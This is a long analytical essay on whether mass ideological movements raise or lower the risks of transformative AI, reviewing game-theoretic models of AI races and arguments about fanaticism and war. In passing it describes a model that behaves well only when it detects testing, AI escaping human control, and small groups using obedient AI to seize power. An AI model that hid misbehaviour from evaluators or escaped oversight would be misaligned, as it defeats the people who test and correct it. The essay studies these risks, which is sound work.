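# Mass Ideological Movements and the Risks of Transformative AI

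## What the question means

Artificial intelligence may eventually change the economy and the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Systems that could do this are called transformative AI. Much of the writing on their dangers focuses on the machines, the companies that build them and the states that compete over them, and less on the political climate of the societies involved. That climate can matter a good deal. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, under a Nazi government and nine months before a world war, and the time and place shaped nearly every early decision about the atomic bomb. Would transformative AI be more or less dangerous if it also arrived amid intense nationalism, millenarian politics or total war?

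A mass ideological movement could raise or lower the danger from an AI laboratory, even if the laboratory started with the same engineers, chips and plans. In a calm decade, an engineer might find that the newest model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. The managers might delay the launch by six months, lose some business to a foreign competitor and publish what they learned. In a country that a movement had mobilized against enemies at home and abroad, an engineer who asked for the same delay might look like a saboteur. A ministry might want the model for surveillance, and the foreign competitor, whose government had heard the movement's speeches, might stop publishing and begin to hurry. But the movement might also have driven a third of the staff into exile and put an incompetent loyalist in charge of research, so that the model arrived years late or never.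 Which setting is more dangerous depends on how large each of these effects is.

### Transformative AI and three risks

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition leaves much to judgement, so Karnofsky added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably suffice. AI might do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. It might perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages. Or it might consist of surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of the transition.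 The surveillance case is the most relevant to political movements, because a ruling party doesn't need AI with a human-like mind to remake its own society.

Transformative AI is still loosely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and asked what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. One of the four refers to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". Power belongs in the definition because a rival government will react to a shift in power long before economists can measure a change in growth. Transformative AI is also broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of them.

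Of the three risks that matter most, loss of control is the one in which the AI systems themselves go wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected a range of definitions and found no agreed one. Some are based on control and others on human oversight, and only some include catastrophe. They share the idea of AI that acts against human wishes in ways people cannot correct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how this could happen without the AI being malicious. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training.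 A system might therefore act quite differently once it is in use, and harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need.

People can deliberately misuse AI without it malfunctioning. Bengio and colleagues list fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. A larger misuse is the seizure of power. A faction, the head of a company or a ruling party could use AI to take over a state or make an existing hold on one permanent. The AI may be perfectly intent-aligned, meaning that it does whatever the person or group in charge of it wants.

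The remaining risk is war over the technology. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a second-order effect, in which a race raises tension between states and almost any event can then start a war. No AI system has to fail, so better engineering does little to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to war. Automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two sides may both expect to win. A state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. They also give reasons to doubt this last route, including that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

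Removing one of these dangers can leave the others in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals people mean to give it, would by itself remove only the danger from misaligned systems. A movement could therefore raise the danger without changing the engineering, by changing who gives the AI its orders.

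### Movements, millenarian hopes and total war

A mass ideological movement is a large, organized following united by a doctrine about how society must be remade or defended. This definition excludes an angry but unorganized public and a small sect, however fierce.

Nationalism, the doctrine that puts the nation's strength or survival above other claims, is the most common basis for mass ideological movements. It varies in intensity, and many nationalists are willing to negotiate with neighbouring countries. Millenarian movements, which can be religious or secular, expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, through either salvation or catastrophe. In the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to cleanse the world of demons, and the war killed more than twenty million people. The two outlooks could lead to different behaviour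 with AI. A nationalist mainly fears that a rival will get it first. A millenarian may see AI as the expected salvation or catastrophe, and someone who expects the present world to end soon has less reason to protect it.

Total war, in which a state devotes its whole economy and population to victory, is a condition rather than a belief. It can occur without an ideological movement in power, as it did in Britain and the United States, which fought the Second World War under elected governments. A movement can also rule without total war, as in North Korea, where a totalitarian doctrine has persisted for more than seventy years since the 1953 armistice. Nazi Germany combined extreme nationalism, the promise of a thousand-year empire and, eventually, total war. It is a vivid example, but the effects of these three factors are hard to separate because any of them could have influenced what it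 did with science and weapons after 1939.

A movement's relation to the state also matters. A movement that holds state power can give a laboratory orders and arrest its staff. Movements outside government put pressure on it through votes, money, street protest or fear, and it may adopt much of a movement's programme just to keep that movement out of office. Other movements are about AI itself. They want to stop the technology or speed it up, and may have no view on the nation or the end of days. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay, counts only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, and considers it almost impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. If so, the more immediate worry is a movement that gains influence in a country already leading in AI.

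### Four channels

A movement can change the danger from AI by affecting four things: pace (how fast developers build AI), care (how much money, time and talent they spend on making it safe), use (what the owner does with it), and agreement (whether rivals can accept limits).

AI development speeds up with money and urgency. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. A mobilized public would presumably make such a programme easier to fund. Faster development is often less careful, though a rich state could build fast and still spend heavily on safety. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work, draw staff and funds away from safety research, and encourage secrecy that prevents public debate about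 the risks.

How a system is used is a separate matter from either. Even the most careful engineering does not protect people from an owner with monstrous aims. It may even make things worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant than an erratic one.

Efforts to reach agreement are already going badly. *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of talks on AI safety has brought no progress", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, relays the view of Stanford University's AI100 project that rules against AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. A movement could make a bargain harder by turning part of it into a sacred value, which its followers refuse to trade for any material gain. A movement might occasionally make a bargain easier, because a leader whose followers never doubt him can sign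 a treaty that would end a weaker politician's career.

The channels can also have opposite effects within a single country. Nazi persecution drove Jewish scientists abroad, which slowed German research and, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts, gave Germany's enemies some of the talent that helped defeat it. But the same hatred would have made the regime's use of any new weapon more harmful. The expected harm is the chance that a regime gets a weapon multiplied by the harm it would do with one. If persecution halves that chance but triples the harm, the expected harm rises by half, whereas if the chance falls to a quarter of what it was, the expected harm falls.

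### Three positions

Those who think mass movements amplify the risk begin with how people might use AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means. It argues that the worst futures may come more from fanatics with intent-aligned AI than from AI that escapes control. It also argues that fanatics make war more likely because they overestimate their chances of winning and see compromise as betrayal.

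The opposite position, that movements reduce the risk, begins with the argument that they can slow AI development. Dogma corrupts the sciences a regime needs, as when Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's doctrines. Persecution drives out talent, and a popular movement hostile to AI might slow it deliberately. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which takes the opposing view, accepts part of this argument and describes dogmatism as a built-in handicap in research. It adds that regimes have often escaped the handicap by letting evidence rule in the fields they need for power while enforcing doctrine elsewhere, and the Soviet Union did succeed in building an atomic bomb.

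The remaining view is that competition between states matters more than what anyone believes. Any government, whether liberal, communist or religious, has a reason to hurry and cut corners if it expects the first country with advanced AI to dominate the rest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk. It defines the term, without mentioning ideology, as a race for strategic or economic advantage that makes unsafe releases more likely.

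Belief still matters, however, because that expectation of dominance is itself a belief. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) distinguish three views. On the dominance doctrine, the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement until nobody can catch up. On the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. On the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the order between states. Only the dominance doctrine gives a government a strong reason to race for mastery, and it is not certain that both powers hold it. Rendall and colleagues see no sign that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judged the story of such a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If a story can start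 a race, a movement that spreads the story can help start it. A movement can also raise what race models call enmity, which is how bad one side thinks it would be if its rival succeeded, and so make a gamble on unsafe AI look better than second place. The amplifying view and the competition view thus disagree largely about whether movements change these perceptions much or rival states would arrive at them anyway.

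### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of a movement, one would compare what happens with and without it, starting with the same technology and rivals. Historical cases rarely allow this comparison because movements tend to grow in countries already in trouble, as the Nazis did in Weimar Germany, so a country with a movement usually differs from a calm one in many other ways. A country without the movement might also race to develop the technology, so the movement accounts only for the difference in risk. That difference includes the effect of a rival speeding up because the movement frightens it, but not the effect of a rival having already been stronger or more hostile.

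The Korean people were split into two states in the middle of the twentieth century, and South Koreans are now more than twenty times wealthier than North Koreans. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents this gap as almost a natural experiment in the effects of fanaticism, while allowing for other factors. Weapons fit the dampening view less well, since the poor, doctrinaire North, which probably spends around a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear programme, has the bomb and the rich South does not. But the two states also had different rivals and allies, and the South could do without the bomb because it has had an American security guarantee for decades.

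### AI in December 2026

The US government already intervenes in the release of advanced AI. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 model to the public after a preview that it had limited to trusted partners at the government's request. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that the government had earlier told OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December the government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual review, sums up part of the year as "AI is building AI",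 which matters for how fast AI advances. Developers are also losing control of AI in small ways. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over what *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) counts as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. People evidently recovered control afterwards, so the incidents don't meet the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, but they happened in peacetime, at a company that no mass movement runs.

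## Formal models of races between hostile rivals

Formal models let researchers change how much two rivals fear or hate each other while keeping everything else the same. They usually use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race, with enmity as one of its variables. Several later papers extend this model or dispute its assumptions.

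### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

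A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a safety level that no team would gain by abandoning if the others kept to it.

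To find it, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, because either AI would succeed with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The expected benefit is therefore εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n and

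s = µ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever µ is at least en. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ = 1, two teams take full precautions and run no risk as long as e is 0.5 or less. At e = 1 they choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk also depends on the technology, because skill counts for more than haste when µ is large. At e = 1, the two teams would run no risk with µ = 2, but would take almost no precautions with µ close to zero.

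The formula uses only the product of enmity and the number of teams, so a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. Suppose that two countries have two laboratories each and that enmity among all four is 0.5. The risk is 50%. If a wave of nationalism doubles enmity to 1 but each government merges its two laboratories, the risk is still 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust to reduce the danger.

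The offset is exact only when the teams are ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
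| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds risk because it gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at 1. A leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. In this version, the merger no longer fully offsets the effect of the nationalism, and the risk rises from 61% to 67%.

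Armstrong and colleagues excluded enmity above 1 from their calculations. At that level, a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Their no-information formula still has an equilibrium there, and for two teams at e = 2 it gives a 75% risk. Much of that risk arises before any team prefers disaster to losing. Raising enmity from ordinary rivalry (0.5) to the point where defeat is as bad as disaster (1) adds 50 percentage points, and doubling it again, into outright fanaticism, adds 25.

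The model also gives every team the same enmity, whereas a mass movement may take hold in only one of two countries. If one team's enmity is 1 and the other's is 0.5 (again an extension of the model), the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the less hostile team about 0.78, and the risk of disaster is 28%. The less hostile team would take full precautions against a rival whose enmity was also 0.5, so it takes fewer here only because its rival is more hostile.

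### Leaders and laggards

Real projects run for years, and a country that is behind can wait, learn and perhaps catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models such a race between two states. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a greater danger of disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is always less than 1. If there is a disaster, both states receive −1.

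Greater enmity either raises the risk in this model or leaves it unchanged, while most of the other variables can raise or lower it, depending on the rest. When enmity is very low, both states can wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and no disaster occurs. At moderate levels, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys it at once, and the leader may take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning.

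This complicates the idea that movements reduce the risk by ruining their own science. The risk would fall if a regime drove out so many experts that it had no hope of winning and dropped out of the race. But if it lost only enough experts to fall slightly behind a rival it had been level with, while its hatred of that rival grew, it would become the desperate laggard in the model.

Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the most powerful version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If that chance is above about 20%, both states can settle on not using that version until one of them has mastered the technology. If it is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. An engineer who reduced the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. At higher enmity, the states are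 already inclined to use the dangerous version, so making it safer is more likely to help. These figures are for the least risky equilibrium. Where several equilibria are possible, two suspicious governments might settle on a riskier one.

The models also differ on secrecy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities then usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is when small leads are decisive. A nationalist government that hid its progress could thus lower the risk in the first model and raise it in the second. An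 earlier draft of the 2023 paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still found that more enmity made the race riskier whatever the players knew, especially where cutting corners was likely to bring victory.

### When a race is a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They criticise the proposal for a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States would build superintelligence first. The case for it, they say, depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They accept both for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

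One consequence is a danger of war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. China might not attack if it did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but this would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to make it more likely that a crisis over Taiwan would lead to war.

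The project could also fail from within. An AI that suddenly outclassed every army and every other AI system would probably have improved extremely fast, and methods of control are least likely to keep up with rapid improvement. Even if the system remained under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

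Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but their argument works only if it goes to the side that races. With that correction, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

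Hostility changes the calculation. If a state valued being betrayed at −8 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would need to be about 53% confident that its rival would hold back before it held back itself. If a movement valued victory over the enemy at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that the enemy had stopped, so the game would no longer be a trust dilemma.

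*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the condition that separates the two games. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. First place is worth A and second place B. A cautious country facing an accelerated one comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Accelerating alone is worthwhile if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The model has no term for hostility, but hostility would lower B. If x is 0.25, c is 1.5, A is 10 and B is 6, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 but loses 1.5, so mutual caution can last. If hostility reduces B to 2, the gain rises to 2 and each country accelerates whatever the other does.

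*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) directly varies something close to hostility. Its "winner's advantage" runs from 0 to 1 and combines hostility with the benefits that spill over to the loser and the speed at which a win becomes military power. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. For evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that with a winner's advantage of 1, a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With an advantage of 0.7, the figure is 0.8 times. If the catastrophe is exactly as bad as the win is good, this modest reduction in the advantage turns a certain race into one that trust could prevent. A state would pause while its rival kept racing only if the catastrophe were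 about nine times as bad as a win is good with an advantage of 1, or six times with an advantage of 0.7.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of supremacy are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

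### Whether ideology raises enmity

All these models assume hostility without explaining where it comes from. Katzke and Futerman's account of states suggests that fear alone could have the same effect. A state that cares above all about survival would count being at the mercy of a rival's superintelligence as a worst case, as bad as losing control of its own. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, this is e = 1 without any ideology. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The government builds it even if nobody involved hates China.

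Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and derives a reckless race from a model with no hostility term. Deployment costs a fixed sum, and the AI then either works safely and delivers a prize or ruins everyone. Because ruin harms a state whichever side deploys, it cancels out when the state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Suppose that the chance of safe AI is 50%, deployment costs 10, ruin is a loss of 100 and the winner takes the whole prize. Deploying first beats letting the rival do it once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment is worth its risks only once the prize exceeds 120. Raising the loss from ruin to 1,000 would leave the threshold of 20 unchanged.

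This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, in whose model a bad enough catastrophe does stop the race. The two models differ on what happens when one side waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and its AI will then be safe. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how near the rival is to finishing and whether it would also stop, which are matters of fact and trust more than ideology.

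Companies can get into the same position. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of competing firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". Safety falls to the minimum whatever the size of the coefficient. The formula leaves out the danger of misaligned AI, so even a country indifferent to its rival would maximize its own capability.

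Some experimental evidence suggests that competition alone can encourage unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more immediate reward but built up a risk to the person who chose it. Participants chose it more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses. The risk was also private, whereas an AI disaster would be shared. The experiment did not vary hostility, so it cannot show how much worse committed enemies would behave.

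So a dangerous race does not require a mass movement. But how much rivals fear one another does not depend on power alone. Stafford and colleagues remark that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. They also call enmity "equally a measure" of how desperate a state is to win, so a single number covers hatred, fear and ambition. Even someone who fears a rival intensely may prefer losing to risking catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test, which puts his enmity towards Nazi Germany below 1 in the models.

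How much ideology can raise enmity depends on what the winner would gain. If the winner could dominate everyone else, any state that wanted to survive would already have an enmity near 1, and a movement could add relatively little. But *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would bring complete domination. If it would not, how much a state would lose by coming second depends on what the winner would choose to do, so the winner's doctrine matters a great deal. A movement that promised to destroy its neighbours would raise enmity in those neighbours even if their own politics were calm.

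A movement may also race because it is confident in its own virtue. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra value a state sees in deploying first because it thinks its AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a state puts its own chance of safe AI at 55% and its rival's at 45%. If ruin costs 100, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. The premium grows with the cost of ruin, so a state that thinks its AI would be safer has more reason to hurry the more it fears catastrophe. If both sides think their own AI would be safer, at least one of them is wrong. Nationalists are presumably more prone to this mistake than most people, though companies that consider themselves unusually responsible can make it too.

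### Beliefs that the models leave out

The players in these models generally judge the danger correctly and agree about it. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and incomplete information among the limits of their work. The 2022 draft on information hazards notes that a state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety. A movement that treats every foreign success as proof of a plot could lead a state to overestimate its rival, and one that despises foreigners could lead it to underestimate its rival. Roussel and colleagues add that they treat nations as single rational actors, although a ruling party is also competing at home to stay in power. Restraint might therefore benefit the country but ruin a leader whose followers regard it as treason.

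Some followers may believe that disaster is impossible because history or God is on their side. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with that belief would see no risk in cutting corners, only a better chance of winning, so it would choose s = 0. Even if its enmity were quite low, its AI would be certain to cause a disaster if it won.

The models also represent the winner's use of a working AI only as something the loser dislikes, so an obedient system controlled by a murderous regime would count as a success.

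Finally, the models assume that everyone would rather live. Even when enmity is as high as e = 2, the two teams prefer a safe victory to disaster, and disaster to defeat, so they still take a quarter of the possible precautions. Someone who expects paradise or a purified world after the catastrophe may value disaster as highly as victory. That person would have no reason to take precautions, and would not be deterred by the threat of shared ruin, on which Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint depends.

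## The argument that fanaticism is the danger

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats a working AI in the hands of a murderous regime as possibly the worst outcome of all, whereas the race models count it as a success. David Althaus posted the essay in February 2026 with co-authors including Clare Harris, who analyzed its survey. The essay is the fullest statement of the view that mass movements amplify the danger from AI. It combines a claim about values, a theory of war, a count of historical atrocities and a survey about punishment, some of which are much better supported than others.

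### Certainty, hatred and violence

The essay's three marks of fanaticism are certainty, hatred of an evil enemy and readiness to use any means. Each comes in degrees, and a person who lacks one is much less dangerous. A "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi beliefs only as firmly as the evidence seemed to warrant, could still be argued out of them. Someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and people who hate but will not use violence do little damage. Strong moral conviction alone is not fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held radical views for the time but stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

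By this standard, many nationalist movements are not fanatical. A movement that bargains with its opponents and leaves office when it loses an election lacks at least one of the traits, even if its rallies are fierce. Even in a fanatical movement, some members merely conform and others joined for their careers.

Most earlier writing on these dangers was about political systems, especially totalitarianism, in which a regime mobilizes the whole population and leaves almost no private life. The essay puts values first for two reasons. First, it argues that fanatics create totalitarian states more than such states create fanatics. Hitler published the Nazi creed in 1925, eight years before taking power, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. They built states that could crush all opposition because their programmes required it. Second, killing millions of people has so far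 required a state, but a small group in control of a superintelligent, intent-aligned AI might not need one. Fanatics could therefore be dangerous even without totalitarian governments.

The first of these reasons explains what the Nazis did with power better than how they got it. The Nazi and Communist parties together won 13% of the German vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. Nazi doctrine had changed little in that time, but the economy had collapsed and the two parties' street violence had provoked more violence. Institutions and economic conditions played a large part in whether the fanatics came to power.

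### Why fanatics might fight more wars

The essay's account of war draws on the political scientist James Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman. They start from the puzzle that wars happen even though there should nearly always be a deal both sides would prefer, since war destroys things they both want.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3, so both would be better off with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, the range of acceptable deals runs from p − a to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are A's and B's costs of fighting. War makes sense only if something eliminates this range or stops the two sides from finding or trusting a deal within it. Fearon and Blattman together describe five problems that can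 do this, and the essay argues that fanaticism makes four of them worse.

Overconfidence is the simplest reason bargaining can fail. If A wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.9, it will demand at least 0.8 of what is in dispute, but B will offer no more than 0.7, so they won't reach a deal. People who think that God or history is on their side seem prone to this error. The jihadist group ISIS had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it set out in 2014 to conquer Iraq and Syria, against a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military.

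Sacred values have a similar effect. If A's followers regard the whole territory as holy, an offer of 0.7 is no better to them than an offer of nothing. A literal example is the site in Jerusalem of the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Temple Mount, which Muslims and Jews both consider sacred.

Wars also happen because the people who start them do not suffer the consequences. If A's ruler suffers only a tenth of the harm, the least A will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.59, which narrows the range of possible deals without closing it. Fanatics in power almost always set up autocracies, where rulers are well protected from the consequences of war. But the essay also describes populations that want to fight, such as the tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries who travelled to join ISIS. This is a different mechanism, because ruler and followers agree. If A's people value the fighting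 itself at 0.2 more than the harm it does them, A will demand 0.8 and no deal is possible.

The essay treats private information as the one cause of conflict that fanaticism does not make worse. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reasons to bluff. The essay does speculate that fanatics may take more risks when they bluff.

The last explanation is a commitment problem. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and that whatever the two sides settle then will last. B would keep at most 0.2 under next year's deal, but can expect 0.3 from fighting now. A could prevent the war with a binding promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody can enforce such a promise. The essay argues that this problem is worse with fanatics, because when people think you are evil and deserve to suffer, their promises of friendship are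 much less believable than their threats.

Transformative AI would aggravate the commitment problem in particular, because a country close to building it may soon become much more likely to win a war. Its rivals would want assurances about how it would use its lead, and they would have less reason to believe those assurances if they came from a movement that called them enemies of God or the nation. A liberal government would also face some of this distrust, because Fearon's argument applies to any rising power. Fanaticism therefore worsens a problem that competition between states already creates.

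### Evidence from experiments and past conflicts

The essay illustrates these mechanisms with wars, but a list of wars cannot show how often fanatical regimes avoid war. North Korea, for example, has not started another full-scale war since 1953. Hitler and Stalin kept their non-aggression pact for almost two years, and ideological enemies joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fairer test would compare people or governments that hold different beliefs but face similar choices.

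Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues ran such a test in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), which the essay cites. They surveyed several hundred each of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, and showed participants different versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One version required a concession over something many participants held sacred, such as land or the Palestinian refugees' right of return. Another added a material benefit, such as money. In a third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the other side's symbolic sacrifice reduced that support.

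The first result supports the essay, since ordinary bargaining made matters worse. The second weakens its claim that no concession is acceptable to people with sacred values, because they responded to a different kind of concession from those in Fearon's model. A movement that saw a limit on AI as national humiliation might therefore accept it more easily if the rival also made a painful symbolic concession, and less easily if the rival offered trade benefits. But the participants were judging imaginary deals and had no power to sign or reject one.

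Research on governments gives more weight to institutions. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2015), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks, linked revolutions to later conflict between states and found the greatest danger where a revolution had produced a personalist dictatorship, in which no party or army can restrain the ruler. Revolutions tend to bring ambitious risk-takers to power, and the new institutions determine whether anyone can stop them. Revolution is only a rough stand-in for fanaticism, because many revolutionaries have been neither certain nor hateful.

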